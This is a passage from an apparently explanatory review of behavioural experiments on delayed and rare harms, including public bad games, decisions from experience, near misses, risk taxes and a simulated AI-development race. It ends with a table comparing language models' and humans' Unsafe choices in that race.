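Egberts and colleagues ran their public bad game in Bonn in 2024. It lasted 20 periods, and the participants knew this from the start. Of the 252 participants, 192 played in groups of four people. Each could contribute between 0 and 15 points per period, with the following payoff in cents:

9 × own contribution − μ × (C<sub>t</sub> + δC<sub>t−1</sub> + δ²C<sub>t−2</sub> + …)

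Here C<sub>t</sub> is the group's total contribution in period t, and δ is the share of past contributions that carries over from one period to the next. With fast harm, δ was 0.1 and μ was 2.7. With slow harm, δ was 0.9 and μ was 0.3. In both cases, each point contributed eventually cost each group member μ/(1 − δ) = 3 cents. The experimenters also deducted the harm that would have occurred after the last period, so that late contributions cost as much as early ones.

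If all four players contribute the same amount, c, in every period, each gains 9c in period t and suffers harm of 12c(1 − δ<sup>t</sup>). The payoff becomes negative once δ<sup>t</sup> falls below one quarter, whatever the size of c. This happens in period 1 with fast harm and in period 14 with slow harm, because 0.9<sup>13</sup> is about 0.254 and 0.9<sup>14</sup> is about 0.229. If everyone contributed the maximum throughout, each player would lose 9 euros over the whole game, but with slow harm each would make a profit in every one of the first 13 periods.

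Egberts and colleagues predicted in a preregistered plan that players would contribute more when harm was slow. Average contributions were 1.2 points higher with slow harm, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also predicted that the trend in contributions would differ between the two conditions, and it did. Contributions rose by about 0.24 points a period with fast harm and 0.30 with slow harm. By the last period, this difference adds about 1.1 points to the gap between the conditions.

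The steeper rise resembles the one under delay in Bologna, and it appeared in a different country and a simpler game. But both results are somewhat fragile. The statistical model in the Bonn study gives each group its own average but not its own trend. With only 24 groups in each condition, this probably makes the difference in trends look more certain than it is. When Egberts and colleagues allowed the trends to curve, no single measure of the difference between them was significant.

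The remaining 60 participants played with three computer players that copied whatever the participant had contributed in the previous period, which removed any question of trust or retaliation. The best strategy was to contribute nothing for 19 periods and the maximum in the last. Only 10 of the 30 people facing fast harm and 5 of the 30 facing slow harm followed it exactly. Contributions stayed flat with fast harm but rose by about 0.13 points a period with slow harm.

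Slow harm can therefore lead people to act against their own interests even when no one else is involved. Misunderstandings between players, which Ghidoni and colleagues proposed as a cause of the rise under delay, cannot explain this result. People seem to act this way at least partly because they have trouble connecting an act with a consequence that builds up over many periods. Playing with other people made the problem worse, raising contributions by about 4.5 points on average.

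Egberts and colleagues argue that poor understanding does not explain behaviour in the human groups, because players who took longer over the test questions contributed neither more nor less. This is weak evidence, because understanding the game leads selfish players to contribute more but public-spirited players to contribute less. A check that allowed for this difference also found no clear pattern, but it was imprecise. With computer partners, there was a single best strategy, and participants contributed about 0.28 points more for each extra minute they took over the questions.

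### Testing the effect of a first loss

Egberts and colleagues claim that players in the Bonn study tried to limit the harm only after they had suffered it themselves. In the four periods after a player's first negative payoff, contributions were lower by 2.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9 points. The researchers conclude that slow harm leads to worse behaviour because it shields people from this experience.

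However, the experimenters did not assign first losses at random, and this analysis was not among their registered predictions. A player can also cause a first loss by cutting contributions. Suppose everyone has contributed 10 points a period under slow harm. In period 10, each player would earn about 12 cents. A player who contributes only 8 that period loses about 6 cents instead, because the benefit falls at once while the accumulated harm hardly changes. If the player then stays at 8, the data will show low contributions after a first loss, even though the player decided to cut back before it.

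The analysis of first losses also fails to adjust for the general rise in contributions, which was about 0.27 points a period over the whole game. With fast harm, a player lost money in the first period unless he or she contributed at least 1.2 times the group average. Many first losses must therefore have come at the very start, when contributions were low anyway.

If a player with fast harm lost money in period 1, did not react to the loss, and followed the average trend, the same method would show contributions about 3.1 points lower in the first period after the loss and 2.3 points lower in the fourth. The reported falls with fast harm were 2.6 and 1.4 points, so the trend alone could have produced them.

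The evidence is better for slow harm. First losses tended to come later when harm was slow, so the rising trend in contributions should have made those after a loss look higher than those before it. Instead, they were lower by about 1.7 points in the first period after the loss and 1.6 in the second. Something probably changed around the time of the first loss, although players who cut back for other reasons could still explain part of the drop.

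The results do not establish that first losses also explain the difference between slow and fast harm. Egberts and colleagues report that the difference in average contributions was not significant after they accounted for these losses, but it was not significant before either, and the estimate fell only from 1.22 to 1.17 points. The significant difference was in how quickly contributions rose, which the analysis of losses leaves out.

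Players with computer partners also contributed less after a first loss, by about 0.8 to 1.2 points in each of the next five periods. Most of these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is hard to tell whether the reaction depends on having other people in the group. A cleaner experiment would impose small losses at random on players in otherwise identical groups.

### Restraint before any damage

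Players in Bonn held back before they had lost anything. According to the estimated trends, they contributed about 6.2 points in the first period with fast harm and 6.8 with slow harm, far below the selfish maximum of 15. People classed as individualistic in a separate test contributed about 2.4 points more than the others on average, so concern for the group probably explains part of this restraint.

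In Bologna, players facing delayed damage emitted about 1.3 units less in the first round of a sequence than players facing immediate damage. No damage had yet occurred in that sequence, although many players had seen damage in earlier sequences. The difference may also reflect the shared 2015 comparison group.

Games with a single catastrophe at the end give clearer evidence of a response to observed risk. Calzolari and colleagues describe a design that Milinski and co-authors introduced in 2008, in which players can keep their money or invest it in preventing a disaster. If the group's total investment is below a known threshold at the end, everyone loses everything with a stated probability. Players cannot learn from the disaster because it comes only after they have made all their choices. Ghidoni and colleagues report that a higher probability of catastrophe still led players to reduce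 their emissions. In later experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, this effect disappeared when players were very unsure where the threshold was.

People can therefore respond to a risk before it causes damage, at least when they know its probability and what would prevent it. Losses were also common in most of these games (in Bologna, about a third of players had an accident in an average round), so the results do not show whether groups would neglect a rare danger, as individuals often do when they learn from experience.

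### Why damage raises risky acts in one game and lowers them in another

Players in Bologna emitted more after an accident, and players in Bonn seem to have contributed less after a first loss. *Is Adversity a School of Wisdom?* (Nicklisch, Köke and Lange, 2016) reports both reactions in the same game, a repeated four-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Cooperation reduced either the probability of a random loss or its size. People cooperated more, and more steadily, when it reduced the probability.

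*Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, a later version of the study, reports that after damage, players who had not been cooperating became more likely to start, and those who had been cooperating became less likely to continue. When no damage occurred, both groups tended to carry on as before. This fits a simple form of learning in which people judge a choice by its most recent result.

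That kind of learning could explain why cooperation lasted longer when it made losses less likely. Cooperators then had more rounds without a loss, and each such round gave them a reason to continue. If cooperation only made losses smaller, cooperators suffered them just as often. But a round without a loss also encouraged people who weren't cooperating to carry on as they were, even though they may just have been lucky.

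Damage can then make a group more careful overall if few members were cooperating beforehand, and less careful if most were. Suppose that after a loss, 30% of non-cooperators start cooperating and 30% of cooperators stop. The expected number of cooperators rises by 0.6 in a group with one cooperator and three non-cooperators, and falls by 0.6 in a group with three cooperators and one non-cooperator.

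This does not fully account for the difference between Bologna and Bonn. Average emissions in the random version were 8.5, closer to the selfish level of 12 than to the cooperative level of 3, so on this reasoning one might have expected accidents to improve behaviour. A loss also meant something different in each game. In Bonn, a negative payoff meant that the harm from everyone's past contributions, including the player's own, exceeded the gain from contributing now, which gave players a reason to want lower emissions. In Bologna, an accident could strike one player and spare three others who had faced the same odds, so the victim had little reason to blame his or her own choices.

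Retaliation also made more sense in Bologna. The game had no known end, and players could see what each of the others had emitted, so a threat to emit more could influence later rounds. Players in Bonn knew when the game would end and saw only the others' total contribution. The regressions on losses in Bologna suggest that caution and retaliation can occur together, and that the direction in which behaviour changes depends on which is stronger. None of the experiments varied these features one at a time, so their results don't show which matters most.

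Whether the damage is shared could also matter. Accidents in Bologna struck players individually, and Ghidoni and colleagues expect that accidents striking everyone at once would cause worse spirals of retaliation. They describe the losses in Nicklisch and colleagues' game as shared by the group. After a loss in that game, some players became less cooperative but others became more cooperative, which should dampen a spiral.

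Even when damage makes people more careful, slow harm can make it hard for them to stay careful. Suppose all four players in Bonn have contributed 10 points a period for 14 periods under slow harm, and each has just had a first loss, of about 3 cents. If they all stop contributing, each will lose about 83 cents in the next period, because the old harm continues with no gain to offset it. If they all carry on, each will lose only about 5 cents in that period. Stopping is still better, because every further period of contributions will eventually cost each player 30 cents more than it earns.

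With fast harm, each member of the same group would lose about 30 cents per period. Stopping would cut that loss to 12 cents in the next period and about 1 cent in the one after. People who judge a choice by its latest result would therefore see restraint rewarded when harm is fast but punished when it is slow. In Bonn, the fall in contributions after a first loss had largely faded by the fifth period. If this explanation were right, the fall should have faded sooner with slow harm, but Egberts and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two conditions.

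## Individual experiments on rare losses and near misses

Losses were common in the group games, but serious harm from a new product is usually much rarer. A firm may make dozens of releases without seeing any. Psychologists have studied how people treat rare losses in experiments where each person chooses alone, which also removes retaliation as a motive.

### Reading about a risk and learning it by trial

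In a decision from description, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while in a decision from experience they know only the outcomes they have seen. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave the same six problems in both forms to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. One problem was a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and no loss otherwise. The gamble's expected loss was slightly larger, at 3.2 points.

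Half of the students read these numbers on a screen, while the others saw two buttons and no numbers. Each press drew one outcome at random, without payment, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for money. Of the students who read the numbers, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who tried the buttons. Only 25 students in each group faced this problem, but the gap was statistically significant, and in all six problems the groups differed in the direction that neglecting rare events would produce.

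The students who tried the buttons stopped early, typically after about 15 draws per problem, or roughly seven per button. An event with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its true rate implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) took the gamble. That is fairly close to the 36% among readers, so much of the gap may come from students who hadn't seen enough of the loss. The students also gave more weight to their latest draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The later half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

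A person who has seen many outcomes can make the same error by thinking of only a few of them. Someone who relies on five outcomes misses a 5% event with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. More generally, as Erev explains in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, most samples of k outcomes miss an event of probability p whenever (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is above one half. Most samples of up to 13 outcomes therefore miss a 5% event.

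### Choosing repeatedly when the odds are known

Firms sometimes have an estimate of the risk before they act, and stated odds seem to prevent this neglect when people make a single choice. Erev cites a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which 80% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

In another experiment that Erev reports, participants gambled more often after they began seeing the results of their choices. They knew the odds and chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They saw no results for the first five choices and took the gamble 49% of the time. They then saw the result of every choice, and after five rounds with results, 65% chose the gamble.

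Participants already knew the odds, so the results gave them no new information. But about 77% of them would have seen the gamble come out ahead five rounds in a row. Both options had an average loss of 1, so taking the gamble was not a mistake in itself. The experiment shows that a short run of good outcomes can affect people's choices more than a probability they have read, even when it is still available to them.

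A large loss does not reliably stop people from neglecting the risk. In other repeated-choice experiments that Erev reviews, people were least likely to adjust to a rare outcome about three rounds after it, and most likely 11 to 16 rounds after it. He attributes this to people looking for patterns and relying on past rounds that resemble the present one. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, and a player in round 64 considers only earlier rounds that followed the same three results the player has just seen. If those results include no loss, about 44 earlier rounds qualify. If they include one loss, fewer than five qualify, and so few rounds will often contain no loss. The gamble then has about a 60% chance of looking profitable, compared with about 50% when the last three rounds had no loss. This could be one reason players in the Bologna climate game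 emitted more after an accident.

### Overestimating a risk and taking it anyway

People can also take a risk that they believe to be larger than it is. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had participants choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Participants mostly chose the gamble, even though they put the chance of the loss at about 25% on average, which would mean losing an average of 5 points a round. A decision-maker who states a high risk may therefore not act on it. Similarly, a firm may publish a worrying risk estimate and still go ahead with a release.

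Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same pattern in three experiments with 412 participants, but they dispute that people were ignoring their own beliefs. Participants played 120 rounds and, from round 41, estimated the chance of a loss in the next round before each choice. Their estimates were low just after a loss and then climbed, as if another loss were becoming due. In the second and third experiments, 83% of participants made fewer risky choices when their estimates were higher, taking the gamble in the many rounds when they did not expect the loss.

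On this account, the average estimate was too high partly because the guesses varied widely, and guesses around a low number have more room to be too high than too low. Participants knew roughly how often the loss occurred, since at the end they recalled about 15 of the 18 losses they had seen.

Managers might similarly sincerely believe that a serious accident will happen eventually, but still approve each release because they do not expect that particular release to cause it. In the experiments, that expectation was mistaken because chance alone determined when a loss came. It would be just as mistaken at a firm whose releases all carry the same independent risk.

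Paying participants for accurate estimates brought their estimates closer to 15%, but the share of risky choices rose, and the increase was significant in the third experiment. Participants had been overestimating the risk, so a more accurate estimate made the gamble more attractive. Better risk assessment makes people more careful only if they had been underestimating the risk.

### Avoiding an option for good after one bad outcome

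Experience can also make people too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their error, while people who underrate it stop choosing it and never find out they were wrong. Even choosing it less often leaves them with less evidence to correct a low opinion.

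The same simple rule can produce both excessive caution and neglect. Suppose an option gains 1 in 95% of tries and loses 10 in the rest, for an average gain of 0.45. A person tries it repeatedly and gives it up for good if the running total falls below zero. A first loss within the first ten tries would push the total below zero, so about 40% of people would abandon a worthwhile option by then. If the loss were 30 instead, the option would lose 0.55 on average, but about 60% of people would see no loss in ten tries and would keep choosing it.

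Which error to expect depends largely on what people can see after they stop taking a risk. In the experiments of Szollosi and colleagues, players saw the results of both options in every round, so those who switched to the safe option kept seeing the gamble succeed. The hot stove effect occurs only when people who give up an option also stop learning about it. A firm that cancels a product after one early accident stops learning about its risks, unless a competitor sells something similar. If the competitor has no accidents for a while, the firm may bring its product back.

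Delay makes the hot stove effect less likely at first, because a harm that takes a year to appear cannot deter a firm in the first few months. By the time the harm appears, the firm may have a long record of profitable releases to weigh against it.

### Feedback that arrives late

Few experiments on individuals delay the feedback itself. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval war game in which 26 players each commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. One AI system advised them on defence and another on attack. Each player completed six games and received a final score after each.

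Scores depended mostly on when players sent out their defenders, and sending them late and gradually worked best. But after a bad score, players often delayed their attack, which affected the score less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that late feedback made it hard for players to tell which decision had caused the failure, so they corrected the wrong one.

The experiment cannot establish that delay caused the mistake, because no group received immediate feedback for comparison and players could see a running score. People might make the same mistake in any game this complicated. Egberts and colleagues tested delay better in the Bonn experiment with computer partners, where they compared slow harm with fast harm and kept everything else the same. But harm in that game was certain, so the results do not show how people respond to a loss that is both rare and late.

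### How people read a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. It can give a firm early warning of a rare danger. If a fault leads to injury only one time in ten, a firm that counts only injuries overlooks about nine near misses for every injury and gets no warning before the first.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people use the information that near misses provide. Participants, including NASA staff, rated the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the failure. In another task, people in charge of a simulated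 Mars rover were more willing to drive through dangerous weather if they knew about earlier near misses.

Dillon and Tinsley later ran experiments with Matthew Cronin and found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Details that show how close the harm came, such as damage to something nearby, encourage people to see it as a disaster that almost happened. If a firm records only whether anyone was hurt, it omits those details and its near misses look like successes.

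### Showing people everyone's outcomes

Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) found in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* that showing people what happened to everybody else made them neglect rare losses more. The study tested the idea that if people neglect a rare loss because they seldom see one, this information might help.

In each of 200 rounds, players chose a button from one of two areas, each with 130 buttons. A button in the safe area almost always cost 2 pence. A button in the risky area cost 1 penny but had a 0.5% chance of costing 200. The average cost was about the same in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. One group saw only the results of their own choices. Every other round, a second group also saw the result of one random button in each area, and a third saw a count of the results from all 130 buttons in each area.

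Nearly half of the counts for the risky area would have included at least one loss of 200. Players who received the full counts still chose risky buttons 34% more often than those who saw only their own results, and players who saw one random result from each area chose them 39% more often. The extra information made almost no difference in a version of the game where the risky area had frequent small losses instead of rare large ones.

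In two further experiments, players saw information from the risky area only. Full counts again increased risky choices, by 22% and 16%, but the differences were only marginally significant. In the last experiment, the risky area was worse on average, costing about 2.5 cents a choice compared with 2.0, so neglecting the rare loss also cost players money.

The likely explanation is that even a count that includes one disaster also includes 129 results better than those in the safe area. In the first experiment, players took slightly less risk after a count that included a large loss than after one that did not, although this difference was also marginal. Two or more large losses had no more effect than one. Players seem to have noticed whether a disaster had occurred but paid little attention to how many. A company report that lists a few serious incidents among millions of uneventful uses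 has a similar form and might reassure readers more than it warns them, although the players risked only their own money.

### Taxing the risky choice

Another remedy is to make the risky option less attractive in rounds when nothing goes wrong. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, offered three options to 85 online participants, who had to learn the odds from the results. The safe option gave 3 points 45% of the time and nothing otherwise. The moderate-risk option gave 2 points but had a 3% chance of an accident that took away 20. The high-risk option gave 1.5 points and had a 6% chance of the same accident. The experiment taxed only the moderate-risk option, and participants played 100 rounds at each tax level.

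| | No tax | Tax of 0.4 per round | Tax of 0.8 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose safe | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| Chose moderate risk | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Chose high risk | 7% | 6% | 23% |
| Accident rate | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

With the low tax, the moderate-risk option paid 1.6 in an ordinary round, slightly more than the high-risk option. With the high tax it paid 1.2, so the high-risk option gave the better result in 94% of rounds. The high-risk option's average payoff was much lower (0.21, compared with 0.56), but people who judge by a limited number of past outcomes would often miss that. Models in which people relied on an average of about 13 to 24 past outcomes fitted the choices best. That is more than the five or so suggested by earlier research, but still few enough for a high tax to backfire.

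The rise in accidents between the low and high tax is better evidence of the tax's effect than the fall between no tax and the low tax. Every participant played the untaxed game first, and people took fewer risks as they gained experience, so practice may explain part of the fall. The order of the two taxed games was random.

In a second experiment, with 161 participants and a safe option that paid a fixed amount, the high tax again led to more accidents than the low one. When the safe option paid 0.6, the accident rate over the last 75 rounds was 3.6% with the high tax and 2.5% with the low tax. When it paid 1.35, the rates were 2.3% and 1.9%. Yakobi and colleagues had predicted that the high tax would reduce accidents when the safe option paid 1.35, because that option was then clearly the best on average and participants had time to learn this.

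The tax backfired because it left the most dangerous option untaxed, so these results do not count against taxes on risk in general. If the high-risk option had carried a tax of 1.6, in proportion to its accident rate, it would have lost 0.1 points even in an ordinary round. A regulator who charges for expected harm, as in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, would tax both options if it could observe both. Such a tax can backfire when the regulator cannot observe some of the risky behaviour. For example, a heavy charge on public releases of AI systems might encourage developers to use risky systems internally instead.

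### Making the safer choice better most of the time

Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, tried to make people safer by using their attention to ordinary rounds. Groups of four were told the odds in full and played 60 rounds of a game modelled on a pandemic. Reckless behaviour earned 1 point but carried a 2% chance of losing 60. Responsible behaviour earned nothing and was safe only if nobody in the group was reckless. Otherwise it carried the same risk.

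Players chose the reckless option 91% of the time. They may have neglected the rare loss, but they may also have expected someone else to be reckless, in which case playing responsibly would have given up the extra point without reducing their danger.

Other groups had a third option, modelled on using a health app. If nobody was reckless, players who chose it gained 2 points 90% of the time and lost 19 otherwise. Its average payoff was lower than that of responsible behaviour, whatever the other players did. Yet players chose it 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16%. The median rate of large losses in a group fell from about 1.5% to 0.8%. The app's better result in most rounds can explain why players preferred it to responsible behaviour, but a desire for the highest average payoff cannot.

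The groups with the third option played a month after the others, so the two sets of players may have differed. In a second experiment, however, reckless choices were again much less common with the app (14%) than without it (74%). Plonsky and colleagues also tried the idea with nursing home employees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled when it also saved employees a little time each day, and stayed high for at least four weeks.

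## Experiments on racing developers

In the experiments so far, a careful player gave up some income but could not be overtaken. A developer that slows down for safety may also lose its market to a rival that does not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave pairs of people this choice in a game played for money. Players could see the risk they were building up, but no damage occurred until the race was over, so those who changed course during the race were responding to the risk they saw or to their rival.

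### The rules of the race

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points immediately, whatever the rival chose (2.4 instead of 1 against Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against Unsafe). The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more progress at the end won a prize of 100 points.

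A player's risk of a setback equalled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine faced a 20% risk. Players saw their current risk in every round, but the computer drew for a setback only once, after the race, and only for the winner. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race, including the prize. The loser kept the points from each round, however many Unsafe choices they had made. If the players tied, each received 50 points and faced their own risk of losing everything.

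Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants received a fixed £2 plus 2 pence per point. The instructions described two companies in a "technological race" and did not mention AI. Each participant played one race, so nobody could learn from a setback and try again.

### What each choice was worth

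The table gives a player's expected points in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
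| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe once, otherwise Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

Matching an unsafe rival can earn more on average than always choosing Safe, even when the maximum risk is 90%. A player who always chooses Safe is sure to lose the race and earns 0.6 points a round, or 5.4 in total. A player who always chooses Unsafe ties and has a 10% chance of keeping 68 points (50 from the prize and 18 from the rounds), an average of 6.8. Matching has the higher average until the maximum risk reaches about 92%. But the advantage at 90% is worth less than 3 pence, and someone who dislikes risk might well prefer the certain 5.4 points.

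When the maximum risk is 90%, a player does better by losing on purpose than by matching the opponent. A player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight finishes half a step behind, which loses the race but avoids the setback risk and keeps 16.6 points. This strategy beats matching when the maximum risk is above about 76%.

A player can beat a rival who is sure to stay Safe with a single Unsafe choice, which wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to 99.4. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, in equilibrium models a firm's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. But in this game, an unconditional commitment would give a selfish rival a reason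 to speed up briefly. A promise to stay Safe only as long as the rival does would work better.

When the maximum risk is 10%, the game hardly poses a safety problem, because two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would earn by always choosing Safe. Mutual safety is better for both when the maximum risk is above about 13%.

### Little response to the size of the risk

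Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both conditions. The data rule out a large effect but are compatible with a true difference of roughly six percentage points in either direction.

At those rates, an average player was heading for a setback risk of about 34% in one condition and 51% in the other, and could see it rising on the screen. In the catastrophe games described earlier, a higher stated probability did make groups more careful. Incentives may partly explain the difference. Against a safe rival, one Unsafe choice is a good reply at both 60% and 90%, so players who expected a safe rival had little reason to treat the two conditions differently. Against an unsafe rival, the best reply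 in the table changes from matching to losing on purpose, but many players may not have thought of losing on purpose.

The comparison is also less reliable than it would have been if players had been randomly assigned to the two conditions at the same time. The 60% condition ran in June and July 2024, and the 90% condition ran between August and October. About 23% of the analysed players in the 60% condition were South African, compared with 43% in the 90% condition.

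After seeing these results, the researchers added the condition with a maximum of 10%, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. One chart caption in the paper reverses the contrast with the other conditions, but the summary statistics are clear. The differences between this condition and the other two were just significant after correction for three comparisons (p-values of about 0.049). They were not significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, other characteristics, and the influence that two players in the same race have on each other. If the effect is real, it is modest, since cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% raised Unsafe choices by only about eight percentage points.

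People's general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. If anything, those who picked riskier gambles were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, though a single gamble is a crude measure of a person's attitude to risk.

### The rival's last move and the fear of falling behind

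The rival's previous move predicted a player's choice much better. In a regression covering 2,888 decisions, a player who would choose Unsafe half of the time after a rival's Safe move would do so about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. The immediate payoffs cannot explain this, since Unsafe gained 1.4 points whatever the rival did. Players may have wanted to protect their chance of the prize, or they may have been reciprocating the rival's move.

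Some of the association could also arise because the rival copies the player. If a player tends to choose Unsafe anyway and the rival copies, the rival's last move will usually be Unsafe, and the player's next Unsafe move will look like a response to it. The association was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which lets each pair have its own average. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as the causal effect of one round on the next.

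The paper takes its title from its result on race position, but the evidence for that result is weaker still. After both players chose Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in the next round. The p-value was 0.048 when the regression included the player's first-round choice and 0.113 when it did not. By the first estimate, a lead of one full step would lower the chance of an Unsafe choice from 50% to about 43%.

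This pattern did not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. For them, the same regressions imply that a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. A simpler regression without interactions also showed a positive association between lead and Unsafe choices across all players. Falling behind could still make people reckless. Unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start, and this could hide a real effect of position. An experiment could separate the effect of position from that inclination by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

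The findings on the rival's moves and on race position came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their registered predictions had failed. Researchers who look for many patterns in one dataset will find some by chance, so these findings need to be tested on a fresh sample. Because no participants developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show that competition raised the number of Unsafe choices. It also cannot show how much people would hold back to protect outsiders, because a setback hurt only the winner.

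### A model of copied strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread because people imitate them. It contains four strategies. Two are Always Safe and Always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. From time to time a member of a simulated population compares strategies with another member, and someone using strategy B switches to A with probability

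1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are the two strategies' expected payoffs and β measures how strongly people favour the better one. If A earns 50 points more than B, the switch is practically certain at β = 2 but has only a 62% chance at β = 0.01. Occasionally a member adopts a strategy at random.

At β = 2, the most common strategy becomes Always Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, the copier that opens with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe at 90%. Against an unsafe rival, the Safe-opening copier ends up half a step behind, which is the deliberate loss worth 16.6 points in the table. The model therefore predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at the two lower risk levels and almost never at the highest. Real players' choices were far from these predictions.

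The model fits the data much better at β = 0.01, where switching is more random. Fernández Domingos and Han take this as a sign that people use similar strategies with a lot of noise. This is weak evidence, because a population split equally among the four strategies would choose Unsafe in half of all rounds anyway, which is fairly close to what people did. The strategies also ignore race position, so the model can't be used to test whether falling behind matters.

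Even the prediction for 90% depends on players having only four strategies. A player facing the copier that opens with Safe could instead play Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in the fifth, and Safe from then on. The race has a 20% chance of ending before the copier can respond. This player would earn about 61 points on average across all possible race lengths, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

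### Other evidence on rivalry and risk

Studies of contests also support the idea that people take risks when they are behind. In their review of this work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people tend to take more risk when their chance of winning is low and when more of the reward goes to the winner. For *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were performing badly took more risk when they were ranked against others or competed in a tournament, while students responded only to the tournament.

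This difference matters for the race experiment, whose participants came from the general public. If a ranking alone pushes professionals to take risks, people who run companies might respond more strongly to falling behind than online volunteers do. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019), a later study of 864 students and 330 professionals, suggests why. Publicly announcing winners or losers made little difference to the professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk for reasons of their own, such as self-image. But these studies concern investment choices, where a bad result costs the investor money and injures no one else.

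Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, is closer to the real setting. Players act as government leaders and company executives, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported that across 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, a race usually developed between the technology firms, "with firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally."

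A simple experiment in which players choose between two buttons could not have revealed that gap between what a firm tells others and what it does, but the evidence for the gap is much less rigorous. It comes from the recollections of the people who ran the games, and no comparison group played under different rules. Players also knew that the game was about an AI race, which may have encouraged them to act one out.

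### Language models in the same race

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could replace human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han, who also co-authored the new study. Each model played against a copy of itself. The researchers compared 60 records per model, each covering one player's first five rounds, with 340 records from the human experiment.

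| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

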